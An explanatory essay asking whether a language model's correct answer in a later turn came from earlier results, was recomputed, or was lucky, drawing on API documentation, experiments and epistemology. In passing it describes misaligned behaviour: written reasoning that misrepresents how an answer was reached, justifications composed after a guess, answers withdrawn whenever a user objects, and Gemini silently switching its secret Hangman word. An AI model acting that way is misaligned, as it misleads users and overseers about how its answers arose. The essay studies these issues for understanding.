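# Whether a language model's correct answer was derived from the earlier conversation or reached by chance

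## How a later answer in a conversation is produced

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. Most conversations with an assistant last several turns, where a *turn* is a user message and the model's reply, and later questions tend to build on earlier answers. The model may have used those answers to produce a correct later reply, or it may have reached the same result without them.

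A small example shows the difficulty. In turn 1 a user writes that a workshop makes 240 parts a day and that 5% are defective, and the model replies that 228 are good. In turn 2 the user adds that the workshop runs 5 days a week, and the model replies that this gives 1,140 good parts. In turn 3 the user asks how many boxes of 12 a week's good parts will fill. The model replies 95, which is correct. At least four routes lead to that number:

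- The model takes the 1,140 from turn 2 and divides it by 12.
- The model makes no use of 228 or 1,140 and starts again from the user's own figures: 240 × 5 / 12 = 100 boxes, less 5%, which leaves 95.
- The model gets as far as 100 boxes and then subtracts the 5 working days instead of 5 percent.
- The model guesses, perhaps because 95 is a plausible number a little under 100.

Subtracting the number of days from the number of boxes makes no sense, but the mistake is surprisingly hard to catch. If the workshop moves to 6 days a week, the method gives 120 − 6 = 114, which is correct, since the 1,368 good parts fill 114 boxes. It works because each working day adds 20 boxes, and the 5% lost to defects amounts to one box per day. With a 5-day week and boxes of 10, the method gives 115 boxes, but the correct answer is 114.

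The user reads 95 in every case. The text the model received before it wrote that number determines which of these routes it could have taken.

### What the model receives

Models read and write text in *tokens*, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. The network takes a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ and computes a probability for every token that could come next, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. This procedure doesn't require the model to calculate an answer before giving it, so if the preceding text makes "95" a likely continuation for any reason, the software will usually draw "95".

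Because of the random draw, the same conversation submitted twice can take two different routes to 95. Developers used to be able to turn the randomness down. *Create a model response*, a reference page for OpenAI's API (the interface other software uses to access the models), still lists a "temperature" setting between 0 and 2, with low values making the output more deterministic. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove that setting whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before it replies. Recent Claude models return an error for any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*.

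The network keeps no record of the conversation between replies. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each request as "independent and stateless", so the earlier messages have to be sent again with each new one. At turn 3 the model therefore receives the text of turns 1 and 2, including its own replies, followed by the question about boxes. Developers can also send the identifier of the previous response instead of the earlier messages, which OpenAI's servers then attach. The earlier text still goes into the model, and OpenAI bills for it again at every turn.

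In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) examine each place where a model could hold information from a conversation, to find out why assistants fail at games in which they must keep a number secret. They rule out the network's weights, the numbers that training fixes, because all users share them and a conversation doesn't change them. A model may recall a well-known textbook problem from its training, but the figures of this particular workshop have to come from the conversation.

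The *context* is everything the model receives when it writes a reply. Much of it is the *transcript*, the visible text from both sides. The context can also hold developer instructions that the user never sees, notes the product has saved from earlier chats, the results of tool calls (such as a web search or a program the model ran), and sometimes reasoning from earlier turns.

Context has a maximum size, called the context window. When a conversation exceeds it, OpenAI's API returns an error by default. If the developer has chosen automatic truncation, the API instead drops items from the beginning of the conversation. If this removed turn 1 of the workshop conversation, the model would lose the 240 parts and the 5% but keep the 1,140 from turn 2. It could still divide 1,140 by 12, or guess, but it could no longer redo the calculation from the daily output.

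### The KV cache

Servers also store a KV cache during a conversation, which can look like a private memory. These language models are transformers, which process each token by relating it to the tokens before it, an operation called attention. Each layer of the network computes two lists of numbers for every token, a *key* and a *value*. When a new token comes in, the network compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens to determine how much weight each one gets, then adds up their values using those weights. Recomputing every key and value for each new token would waste a lot of computation, so the server stores them in the KV cache.

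Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that the keys and values at each position are a deterministic function of the tokens up to that position and the fixed weights. The only random step is the software's draw of each token. The cache therefore contains no information beyond the tokens the network computed it from.

While processing turn 2, the network may well compute the gross weekly output, 1,200 parts, somewhere in its keys and values without writing it out. That unwritten number could then influence the answer in turn 3. If the server deletes the cache and feeds in the same text, the network computes the same keys and values again, including the 1,200. This takes extra time and money but doesn't change the probabilities of the next token. Servers do free this memory after a request. Providers also keep caches for text openings that are used repeatedly, but these help only when the new request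 begins with exactly the same tokens and reaches the same machine.

A later answer can depend on an intermediate value that was never written out, as long as the network can compute that value from text still in the context.

### Whether reasoning survives the turn

Many current models write *reasoning tokens* before the visible reply, in which they restate the problem, try out calculations and check them. These tokens are sampled like any others and are part of the context while the model writes its reply. In turn 2, such a model might write in its reasoning that the workshop makes 1,200 parts a week, that 5% of these is 60 and that 1,140 remain. The user sees only the 1,140. Whether the 1,200 is still in the context in turn 3 depends on the company, the model version and a setting.

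At OpenAI it used to disappear. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, as the guide stood when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model, describes a conversation that carries over input and output tokens and discards the reasoning. In the current version of that guide, OpenAI still gives this as the default for models released before GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 models receive the available reasoning from earlier turns by default. Developers can choose with a setting called `reasoning.context`:

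- `current_turn` gives the model only the reasoning from the turn in progress.
- `all_turns` adds compatible reasoning from earlier turns.
- `auto` applies the default of the model in use, as does leaving the setting out.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's newest models keep reasoning from earlier turns by default. The reference page gives defaults for the GPT-5.6 family and for earlier models, but doesn't cover GPT-6. The GPT-6 guide lists kept reasoning among the features GPT-6 shares with GPT-5.6, without giving a default, and the reasoning guide lists GPT-6.1 Sol as a model that accepts `all_turns`. Every response includes the mode that applied, so a developer can check it afterward.

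Even `all_turns` does not guarantee that the model can use its earlier reasoning. It has an effect only if the request gives access to that reasoning, either through a conversation stored with OpenAI or because the developer sends back the complete history, including the encrypted reasoning. OpenAI removes the reasoning when a conversation switches to another model family or to a less capable model. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also removes the reasoning after certain edits to earlier text.

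Anthropic, which calls reasoning "thinking", has moved in the same direction. On its older models, the API strips all earlier thinking by default once the user sends a new message, and Anthropic says the conversation is then processed "as if the thinking blocks were never there". On newer models, the API keeps earlier thinking by default. Developers can override either default.

| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns, by default |
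|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Left out |
| GPT-5.6 family | Kept |
| GPT-6 and its successors | No stated default; each response reports the mode |
| Claude Opus before 4.5, Sonnet before 4.6, Haiku up to 4.5 | Left out |
| Claude Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Kept |

Other developers' models keep their reasoning under different conditions. According to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash can keep its reasoning in ordinary conversation, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash keeps it only in contexts with tool calls.

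These defaults apply only to earlier turns. Within a turn the reasoning normally stays in place, even if the reply takes a long series of tool calls, which Anthropic counts as a single turn. The rules are for developers who use the API, and someone typing into a consumer app may have no way to find out which of them applies. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that there is no documentation on whether a consumer voice product keeps reasoning between turns.

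### What the user can read

Anthropic never returns the raw text of the model's reasoning. At most, the user sees a summary written by a different model, and on newer Claude models the field is empty unless the developer requests the summary. The full reasoning travels with the response in encrypted form. When the developer sends it back at the next turn, Anthropic's server decrypts it and, on models that keep earlier thinking, puts the original text into the context, where the model can read it.

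Similarly, OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens but provides summaries on request. Asking the model in the chat to repeat its reasoning is not a dependable workaround either, as Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse.

### The workshop conversation under both rules

In a variant of the example, the user asks in turn 2 only whether a week's good parts will cover an order for 1,000. The model works out 1,140 in its reasoning and replies that they will, but never states the number. Turn 3 and its answer are the same as before.

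If the system has dropped the reasoning, the model no longer has the 1,140 and must produce it again, from the 228 in turn 1 or from the daily output, before it can divide it by 12. The KV cache does not preserve the number, because removing the reasoning changes the token sequence, and the keys and values stored after that point no longer match. Anthropic describes this effect for its own caching. The only trace of the dropped reasoning is the visible reply, which here was little more than a yes. The model's work in turn 3 is therefore at least partly a new calculation, even if it repeats the old one exactly.

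If the system has kept the reasoning, the 1,140 is in the context and the model can use it directly, so the answer may rest on a number that the user has never seen. Someone who checks the transcript will find 240, 5%, 228, 5 days, a yes and finally 95. They would naturally conclude that the model had worked out the weekly total in turn 3, which would be wrong, but nothing in the visible text would show the mistake.

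Reasoning kept from earlier turns can also mislead the model. If the user says in turn 3 that the defect rate is really 10%, the right total is 1,080 parts, or 90 boxes, but the earlier total of 1,140 is still in the context. OpenAI's migration guide *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* advises using `all_turns` only while the objective and assumptions remain stable, and returning to current-turn reasoning when the old reasoning may be stale or misleading.

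### How much the difference matters

A fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, helps illustrate the difference between losing a model's cache and losing earlier text. When a session has been idle for a while, its cached keys and values are no longer available, so the server has to process the whole context again when the user returns. To shorten that wait, Anthropic shipped a change on March 26, 2026 that was meant to clear older thinking once from any session idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the clearing was repeated at every turn from then on, and Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive" until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. According to InfoQ (2026), Claude kept working, but with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Losing the cache alone would only have added processing time. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic traced the complaints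 of those weeks to three separate changes, but the difference is what one would expect.

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, measured the effect in a controlled experiment. They tested eight open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on tasks of 2 to 8 turns from BFCL, a benchmark for operating software tools. In one condition, the models received all of their earlier reasoning. In another, the researchers deleted the reasoning from every earlier turn but kept the models' actions and their results. An automatic checker scored each session blind to the condition. The researchers ran the whole experiment with three random seeds.

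The effect of deleting a model's earlier reasoning ranged from a drop of 51.3 percentage points in success rate to a rise of 3.9 points. The number of parameters did not explain the spread, since the effect varied by 51.5 points among models with 32 billion parameters. For the models whose success rates fell most, later success clearly depended on text that users of commercial services normally don't see. If a model's success rate did not fall, the visible actions and results may have been enough to go on, or the model may have rebuilt its reasoning at every turn, and success rates cannot distinguish these explanations.

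Other results also vary with the model and the task. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a gain of about 2 to 5% from keeping earlier reasoning, for Qwen3 models on the multi-turn part of the same benchmark. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* tested social conversations such as persuasion and bargaining. Keeping the reasoning of Qwen3.8-Flash lowered the average result in three of four settings, but in the fourth, bargaining, the average margin rose from 0.51 to 0.57. The number of reasoning tokens fell in two settings and rose in the other two, whereas it should have fallen in all four if keeping the reasoning simply reduced the need to repeat it.

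All of these experiments vary the hidden text. A result that the model stated openly stays in the transcript under every rule described above, unless the conversation outgrows the context window. The model can therefore divide 1,140 by 12, but having the result in the transcript doesn't guarantee that it will. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compared models that received their own past replies with models that did not, using mathematical word problems whose details arrive over several turns. In some of the cases where a model did better without its past replies, an invented detail from an early reply had spread through the later turns. In another, an earlier reply had led the model to misinterpret the task and compute the whole problem from scratch instead of building on the results it already had.

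## What it means for an answer to be derived, recomputed or lucky

A method is *sound* if it starts from correct information and reaches the answer through steps that support it. Whether the method was sound is a separate question from what the answer depended on. A model can use a sound method to solve a problem from scratch, and it can reach the right answer by accident even when it builds on its earlier results.

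The four routes from the workshop conversation fill three cells of a grid. The top right cell holds a fifth route.

| | Sound method | Unsound method |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an earlier result | 1,140 / 12 | 1,140 / 10, then × 5/6 |
| Uses no earlier result | 240 × 5 / 12, less 5% | 100 boxes minus 5 days; a guess a little under 100 |

In the fifth route, the model takes the 1,140 from turn 2 and makes two mistakes. It reads the box size as 10, which gives 114 boxes. It then multiplies by 5/6 to convert a six-day week to a five-day week, although the 1,140 already covers five days, and gets 95. Misreading the box size alone would have given 114, and the needless scaling alone would have given 79. The mistakes cancel because 10/12 happens to equal 5/6.

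Recomputing is sometimes better. If the model had mistakenly written 1,104 in turn 2, dividing that number by 12 would give 92 boxes, while starting again from 240 parts a day would still give the correct answer of 95.

Recalled answers also belong in the bottom row. If the workshop problem came from a well-known textbook, the model could recall 95 from its training without calculating anything. If it would also have given 95 to a user whose defect rate was 4%, it was right only because this user's figures happened to match the textbook's.

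### Correct by luck

Philosophers have studied this kind of accident mostly in people's beliefs. On a definition common around 1960, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it and they are justified in believing it. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gives two cases that meet all three conditions but don't seem to be knowledge.

In one case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job and, without knowing it, has ten coins in his own pocket. In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford and is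 driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

A guess of 95 is a simpler kind of luck, since nothing justified it. The case would be closer to Gettier's if the model miscalculated in turn 2 and reported 1,150 good parts. In turn 3 it would divide 1,150 by 12, get 95.8 and answer that the parts will fill 95 boxes. Its reasoning in turn 3 would be faultless, as Smith's inferences were, but the answer would be correct only because any total from 1,140 to 1,151 fills 95 boxes. With boxes of 10, the same error would have led the model to answer 115 instead of 114.

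Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, describes the general pattern as bad luck cancelled out by good luck. She constructs such cases by starting with a belief that is well justified but false, then adding an unrelated accident that makes it true. She argues that this method produces counterexamples to any definition of knowledge in which justification makes truth likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the workshop example, no check of the reasoning in turn 3, however strict, can rule out luck if the total from turn 2 goes unchecked.

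*Anti-luck epistemology and pragmatic encroachment* (Pritchard, 2020) defines an event as lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in close possible worlds where the relevant starting conditions are the same. Close possible worlds are ways things could have gone with only small differences. A lottery win is lucky, unlike the sunrise, because a slightly different draw would have produced another winner. Luck also comes in degrees. A person is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses them by inches than if it misses by a few feet.

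According to Pritchard, luck undermines knowledge when a belief is true only by luck, given how the person formed it. Luck in getting the evidence is harmless. For example, someone who happens to pass a door at the right moment and clearly overhears a conversation can still learn something from it. Similarly, if a long conversation has nearly filled the context window and automatic truncation has stopped just short of turn 2, it is luck that the 1,140 is still there, but dividing it by 12 is just as sound.

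It is less clear how often a belief must be false in close worlds to count as lucky. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* attributes the view that it must be false in most of them to Pritchard's 2005 work. *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* (Pritchard 2012) uses a sliding scale that allows no error in the very closest worlds and more error in worlds further away.

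Arithmetic is a problem for this account. Given the user's figures, 95 is the right answer in every possible world, so a belief in it could never have been false, even if it came from a guess. Pritchard's solution is to consider everything the same method would have produced, including different answers to the same question. Someone who flips a coin to settle mathematical questions may come to believe that 2 + 2 = 4, but the same method could easily have led them to believe that 2 + 2 = 5.

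### The route that subtracts the working days

We can apply this to the model that computes 100 boxes and subtracts the 5 working days. Let *q* be the number of parts made per day, *r* the defect rate, *b* the number of parts per box and *d* the number of working days. If we ignore a partly filled last box, the good parts fill *dq*(1 − *r*)/*b* boxes, but the model computes *dq*/*b* − *d*. The two are equal only if *qr* = *b*, which means that one day's defective parts exactly fill one box, as they do in the example.

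| Change to the example | Correct answer | Boxes minus days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 |
| 4 working days | 76 | 76 |
| 4% defective | 96 | 95 |
| 10% defective | 90 | 95 |
| Boxes of 15 | 76 | 75 |
| 300 parts a day | 118 | 120 |

The condition *qr* = *b* does not include the number of days, so testing the method only by changing that number would reveal no errors. Small changes to any of the other figures make the method give a wrong answer, and the original answer was lucky by Pritchard's standard if those changes count as close.

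Whether they do depends on how one describes the method. "Subtract the days when a day's defective parts fill one box" is always right, while "subtract the days" is usually wrong. In *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, Zhao presents this as a general problem for Pritchard's approach. A narrow description of how someone formed a belief leaves few cases to compare, so luck can go unnoticed, but a broad one includes so many cases that people would count as knowing very little.

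This problem arises in practice for language models because their tokens are drawn at random. Suppose a model divides 1,140 by 12 in half of its runs and guesses in the other half. An answer it reaches by dividing is lucky if the method is defined broadly, as whatever this model does with this conversation, but not if it is defined narrowly, as division. The narrow definition is better for explaining how one particular answer came about, and the broad one is more useful for deciding how far to rely on the model next time.

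A method can also be right every time without being sound. Suppose the model mistakenly takes another 5% off the 1,140, which leaves 1,083, and reduces the box size by 5%, to 11.4 parts. The result is 1,083 / 11.4 = 95, which is correct because the two mistakes cancel, as they would with any figures. Zhao describes a similar case in which a man's friend lies to him but is mistaken about the facts, so the man ends up with a true belief. The belief could not easily have been false, yet Zhao still regards it as true by luck.

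Pritchard accepts that reliably true beliefs can fall short of knowledge. In one of his examples, a man predicts the weather by flipping a coin while a helpful demon changes the weather to match. Pritchard therefore also requires that the person's success owe a good deal to their own ability. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that this addition doesn't solve the problem with mathematical beliefs either. Judging soundness therefore requires examining the steps as well as how often they lead to the right answer.

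### What it takes to use an earlier result

The 1,140 is in the transcript however the model reaches its answer, so a good reason to answer 95 is always available. Bondy and Pritchard (2016), in *Propositional epistemic luck, epistemic risk, and epistemic justification*, discuss the same situation in people, using John Turri's example of two jurors who have followed a trial closely and correctly believe that the defendant is guilty. One believes it because of the evidence, while the other knows the same evidence but believes it only because the man looks suspicious.

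Bondy and Pritchard add that a person can use a good reason badly, through a method that would have relied on it even if it had been a bad reason. So using the 1,140 is not enough to make the answer sound. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, likewise argues that a belief can be unjustified even when the person has good reasons for it and bases it on them.

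Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which a person holds it the *basing relation*. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out several accounts of this link, which differ on what would show that a model used turn 2.

#### Causal accounts

On a causal account, a person holds a belief for a reason if the reason causes the belief in an appropriate way. In Kevin McCain's version, one thing causes another, roughly, if intervening to change the first would change the second in a regular way. In the workshop example, the evidence that the 1,140 in turn 2 caused the answer in turn 3 would be that the answer changes when someone edits that number. This is easier to investigate in a model than in a juror, because a researcher can edit the text and run turn 3 again.

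A reason can cause a belief in the wrong way. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, becomes rattled, spills a cup of tea and then believes their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief, but it isn't the reason for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

Similarly, suppose the model's reply in turn 2 of the workshop conversation was just "1,140", with no working. In turn 3, the model copies this format and correctly guesses 95. If the turn 2 reply had been longer, the model would have written out a calculation in turn 3 and perhaps made a mistake. The turn 2 reply therefore helped cause the correct answer, but only through its format. A researcher who deleted that reply and saw the answer change might wrongly conclude that the model had used the number 1,140.

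Philosophers have proposed several ways to exclude such chains. McCain counts only direct causes, which excludes the spilled tea. But this also means that a conclusion reached through several inferences is not based on the reasons it started from. If the model computed 1,140 from 228 and then 95 from 1,140, the 95 would be based on the 1,140 but not on the 228, although McCain would still say that it depends on the 228.

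Turri instead requires that the causal process show a *cognitive trait*, such as a habit of reasoning in a certain pattern. A model would show evidence of such a pattern if its answer changed with the number in turn 2 across a range of edits, giving 100 boxes for 1,200 parts, 90 for 1,080 and 110 for 1,320. Copying the format could not produce this series.

#### Counterfactual accounts

Another test is whether the model would still have answered 95 without the 1,140. If not, the answer depended on that number. But the answer may have depended on it even if the model would still have said 95, because the model may have had another way to get there. When someone deletes the reply in turn 2, the model can work out 95 again from the user's figures. It may have used those figures in the original conversation too, or it may have divided 1,140 by 12 and gone back to the figures only once the 1,140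 was gone.

An effect is *overdetermined* when two causes both contribute to it and either would have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a table with four legs at the corners and one in the center. Either the four or the one would keep it standing. A network could likewise calculate 95 both from the 1,140 and from the daily output while processing the same text, with both calculations contributing to the answer. A backup calculation is different because it runs only when the first is blocked, but in both cases deleting the 1,140 leaves the answer unchanged.

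Marshall Swain's counterfactual account deliberately includes some backup reasons. Roughly, a belief is based on a reason if the reason caused it, or would have caused it had the actual causes been absent and the person still held both the reason and the belief. One could look for evidence of a backup by removing the user's figures and leaving the 1,140 in place. If the model then divides 1,140 by 12, this suggests that the 1,140 was available as a backup for the original answer.

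Swain's definition is too broad for deciding what actually produced the answer. A model that recomputed from 240 parts a day would still count as having based its answer on turn 2, as long as it would otherwise have used the 1,140. Joseph Tolliver raised a related objection about the direction of support. A student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from that. If the student had not taken the measurement but still held both beliefs, the belief about the period would have supported the belief about the length. Swain's definition therefore seems to make the calculated period a reason for believing the measured length. The same confusion could arise with a model that reaches 95 by recomputing and then checks that 95 × 12 = 1,140.

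Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional account, on which a person bases a belief on a reason if they are disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose the reason. To test a model this way, one could tell it after turn 3 that the 1,140 was wrong and see whether it withdraws the 95. Withdrawal would be weak evidence that the 95 was based on the 1,140, since a model that changes its answers whenever a user objects would do the same.

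#### Doxastic accounts

On a doxastic account, a belief is based on a reason if the person believes the reason is a good one, even if the reason didn't cause the belief. Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer supports this view. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer reads the cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth, and has complete faith in them. The lawyer then finds a complicated but correct argument for the same conclusion. Only the cards, not the argument, could overcome the lawyer's strong wish to believe that the murderer of all eight victims has been found.

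Lehrer holds that the argument can still give the lawyer knowledge. If knowledge requires basing a belief on a good reason, then the lawyer's belief must be based on the argument, even though the cards caused it. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing. In his view, a lawyer who believes the client is innocent only because of the cards doesn't know it.

For a model, the corresponding evidence would be a statement that the 1,140 supports the answer, such as "we had 1,140 good parts, and 1,140 / 12 = 95". A model could write this after guessing 95, which would put it in the lawyer's position. The argument would be correct and would help a reader check the answer, but it would not show where the answer came from. Goldman's view is more helpful on that question.

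The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a cult member, Ezekiel, whose leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but it would be odd to say that all his beliefs now rest on his belief in God. Similarly, if a user writes "use your earlier result", the model might mention that result in its reply whether or not it used it.

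#### Doing without beliefs

All of these accounts are about people, and the causal ones usually treat both the reason and the belief as mental states. Applying them word for word to a model would assume that the model believes its answers. For causal and counterfactual accounts, this assumption is easy to avoid by replacing the belief with the model's answer, and the reason with a piece of text in the context or a value the network computes from that text. One can then ask whether editing the 1,140 changes the answer without deciding whether the model believes anything. Pritchard's account of luck needs only a method and the answers it would give in similar cases.

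The doxastic account is harder to apply without belief, because it requires a belief about how the reason relates to the conclusion. The closest substitute is the model's answer when someone asks whether the 1,140 supports 95. But that answer is just more text from the model, and it may be unrelated to how the model reached 95.

### A working definition

An answer is derived from a piece of earlier content if three conditions hold:

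1. The model used that content in producing the answer.
2. The model used it for what it says, as opposed to its format, length or position.
3. The content supports the answer: it is correct, and the steps from it to the answer are sound.

The model that copied the format of turn 2 and guessed does not meet the second condition. The model that misread the box size and then scaled down the result fails the third, as does the model that started from a wrong total of 1,150. One could relax the third condition and say that this last model derived its answer from a false result, which would be closer to everyday usage. But then a derived answer could be correct by the kind of luck that Gettier described.

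Testing the first two conditions requires evidence about the model, such as the results of interventions. For the third, a reader can check the content against the transcript, but must know what the steps were to check them.

An answer is always derived from particular content. The recomputed 95 is derived from the 240 parts, the 5% and the 5 days, but not from the 1,140. A model that calculates 228 × 5 / 12 derives its answer from the result of turn 1 but not from that of turn 2. If no content is named, a *derived answer* meets the conditions for at least one intermediate result, while a *recomputed answer* meets them only for facts the user supplied.

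In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found that the terms researchers use to evaluate written reasoning are far from standardized, and sorted the criteria into groups. A step is *grounded* if it is factually true according to the question and any documents supplied with it. It is *valid* if it contains no errors, which can mean that it follows from the previous steps or that its calculation is correct.

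*Faithfulness* has two meanings in this research. The more common one is logical consistency with the question and the previous steps, for which *consistency* is the clearer word. The other is that the written reasoning accurately represents what happened inside the model, and faithfulness has only this meaning here. An answer can have any of these properties without being derived from turn 2:

| Property | What it concerns | Example without derivation from turn 2 |
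|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Agreement with the information given | The model quotes the 240 parts, 5% and 5 days correctly, then subtracts the days from the boxes |
| Validity | Correctness of each step | The model recomputes 95 from the user's figures without a mistake |
| Consistency | Agreement with earlier text | The model guesses 95, which agrees with turn 2 because 95 × 12 = 1,140 |
| Faithfulness | Match between written reasoning and what produced the answer | The model subtracts 5 days from 100 boxes and openly writes that it did |

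Another of Lee and Hockenmaier's criteria is *coherence*, which asks whether the earlier steps provide what a step needs. Their example is a step that adds 42 to 16 when nothing before it explains where the 42 came from. In a conversation, whether a step seems coherent depends on how much text the grader sees. If the model begins turn 3 with "1,140 / 12 = 95", a grader who reads only that reply can't tell where the 1,140 came from, but one who has also read turn 2 can.

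An answer can also be derived without written reasoning. If the model replies only "95" in turn 3, it may still have divided the 1,140 by 12, even though it wrote no steps to grade for groundedness or validity.

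## Why the answers alone do not show how they were reached

Suppose someone has nothing to go on except a model's replies. The argument that these can't reveal the route to an answer has three premises:

1. Two procedures give the same output on every question asked.
2. The person judging them sees only the questions and the outputs.
3. What this person can learn from the outputs depends only on what the outputs are.

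The person must therefore reach the same verdict on both procedures. If one procedure used turn 2 and the other didn't, any definite verdict is wrong about one of them.

Language models draw their replies at random, so for them the first premise should say that both procedures give each possible output with the same probability. Any record of replies is then equally likely under either procedure, P(record | A) = P(record | B), so seeing the record doesn't change the odds of A against B. There may still be good reasons to favor A, but they don't come from the outputs. For example, few people would seriously suspect a model of subtracting days from boxes.

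The philosopher Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could respond identically to every possible input and still process information differently.

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one in which four units feed signals back to each other and one in which the signal travels along a chain. When the researchers set the input and read the output two steps later, both networks gave every output with exactly the same probability, so no number of such trials could distinguish them. Recording a single unit inside the network was enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 on which network it was in about 17 trials. At other delays, the output probabilities can differ.

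Language models that perform alike can also work differently inside. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. All ten were 91 to 99% accurate on a task that requires choosing the right one of two names. In two runs, a single attention head, one of the model's 144 attention components, was enough to produce the answer. Four runs needed two heads, three needed three, and the smallest set found in the last run had five. These models don't give identical outputs, so they don't meet the first premise exactly, but their accuracy is weak evidence of how they work.

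### Which questions to vary

Whether the first premise holds in the workshop conversation depends on what the user asks next. The model that subtracts the number of days from the number of boxes is correct for any number of days, even 50 (1,000 − 50 = 950), but it gives a wrong answer if the user changes the defect rate to 10%.

Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, worked out how many different changes such a test needs. They consider systems whose answer is a product of powers of the inputs:

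*y* = κ · *v*₁^θ₁ · … · *v*ₙ^θₙ

The exponent θᵢ expresses how strongly the answer depends on input *i*, and an exponent of 0 means that the system ignores it. If a tester multiplies the inputs by factors *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, the answer changes by a ratio that satisfies

log(new answer / old answer) = θ₁ log *a*₁ + … + θₙ log *a*ₙ

Each change therefore gives one linear equation in the *n* unknown exponents. The tester needs at least *n* independent equations to find them all, and making the same change larger only gives a multiple of an equation the tester already has.

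If we count the share of good parts, 95%, as an input, the correct answer for the workshop is days × parts per day × share of good parts / box size. The exponents are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so it takes at least four independent changes to test whether a model uses all four inputs. Some changes do not distinguish the correct method from a wrong one. If the workshop doubles both its daily output and its box size, the correct answer is still 95, but a model that ignores both numbers would also say 95, and so would the one that subtracts the days.

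Four changes are a minimum, since the theorem covers only methods that are products of powers. A method outside this family, such as subtracting the days, could pass four well-chosen tests and fail a fifth.

Khanbayov and colleagues also asked three models that accept video how fast a droplet was falling past a ruler. They changed the labels on the ruler, which should have changed the answer in proportion. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 1.5 meters per second in 214 of 243 cases. When the researchers told it to give that answer whatever the video showed, it did so in all 81 cases. The test therefore couldn't show whether a model had failed to use the ruler or was following an instruction to ignore it. The experiment used only 27 clips from a single setup, but a larger sample wouldn't remove this ambiguity.

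The same algebra explains why varied questions can't distinguish a derived answer from a recomputed one. In turn 3 the context also contains a fifth number, the weekly total of 1,140. One model divides this total by the box size, and another starts again from the daily output. In a consistent conversation, the total always equals days × parts per day × share of good parts. If the user starts over with a defect rate of 10%, the total in turn 2 becomes 1,080, and both models answer 90. No set of consistent conversations can therefore vary the total independently of the other four numbers. To do that, someone has to change the 1,140 and leave the user's figures alone, which makes the conversation inconsistent.

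### A secret the model is supposed to keep

The workshop's intermediate results are all in the transcript. In some games, the model has to rely on an earlier choice that it must not write there. A host in Hangman chooses a secret word, shows a blank for each letter and says whether the letters the player guesses are in it. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, use four definitions to analyze such tasks:

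- In a *private state interactive task*, the assistant privately chooses a secret *s* and then answers each message *x* according to a fixed rule R(*s*, *H*, *x*), where *H* is the visible conversation so far.
- A *public-only chat agent* draws each reply from a distribution π(· | *H*, *x*), which depends on nothing but the visible conversation.
- An agent has *hidden-state consistency* if all its replies are the ones the rule requires for one fixed secret.
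- An agent has *public underdetermination* if at least two secrets fit the visible conversation until the rules of the task settle which one it is.

They prove that no public-only chat agent can guarantee both properties. Suppose the board shows six blanks and the secret could be "galaxy" or "jungle". The player asks whether there is an A. The correct answer is yes for "galaxy" and no for "jungle", but the agent sees the same text in both cases, so it has the same probability of saying yes. It can't be certain to answer correctly in both. Writing the word into the conversation would solve this but reveal the secret.

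Baldelli and colleagues saw this happen in November 2025, when they played Hangman with Google's Gemini 3. The summary of its reasoning showed that it chose "GALAXY" in the first turn. When they asked for an A in the second turn, the summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A. The visible replies, six blanks and then no A, were consistent with "jungle", so a player who hadn't opened the summary would have had no reason to suspect that the word had changed.

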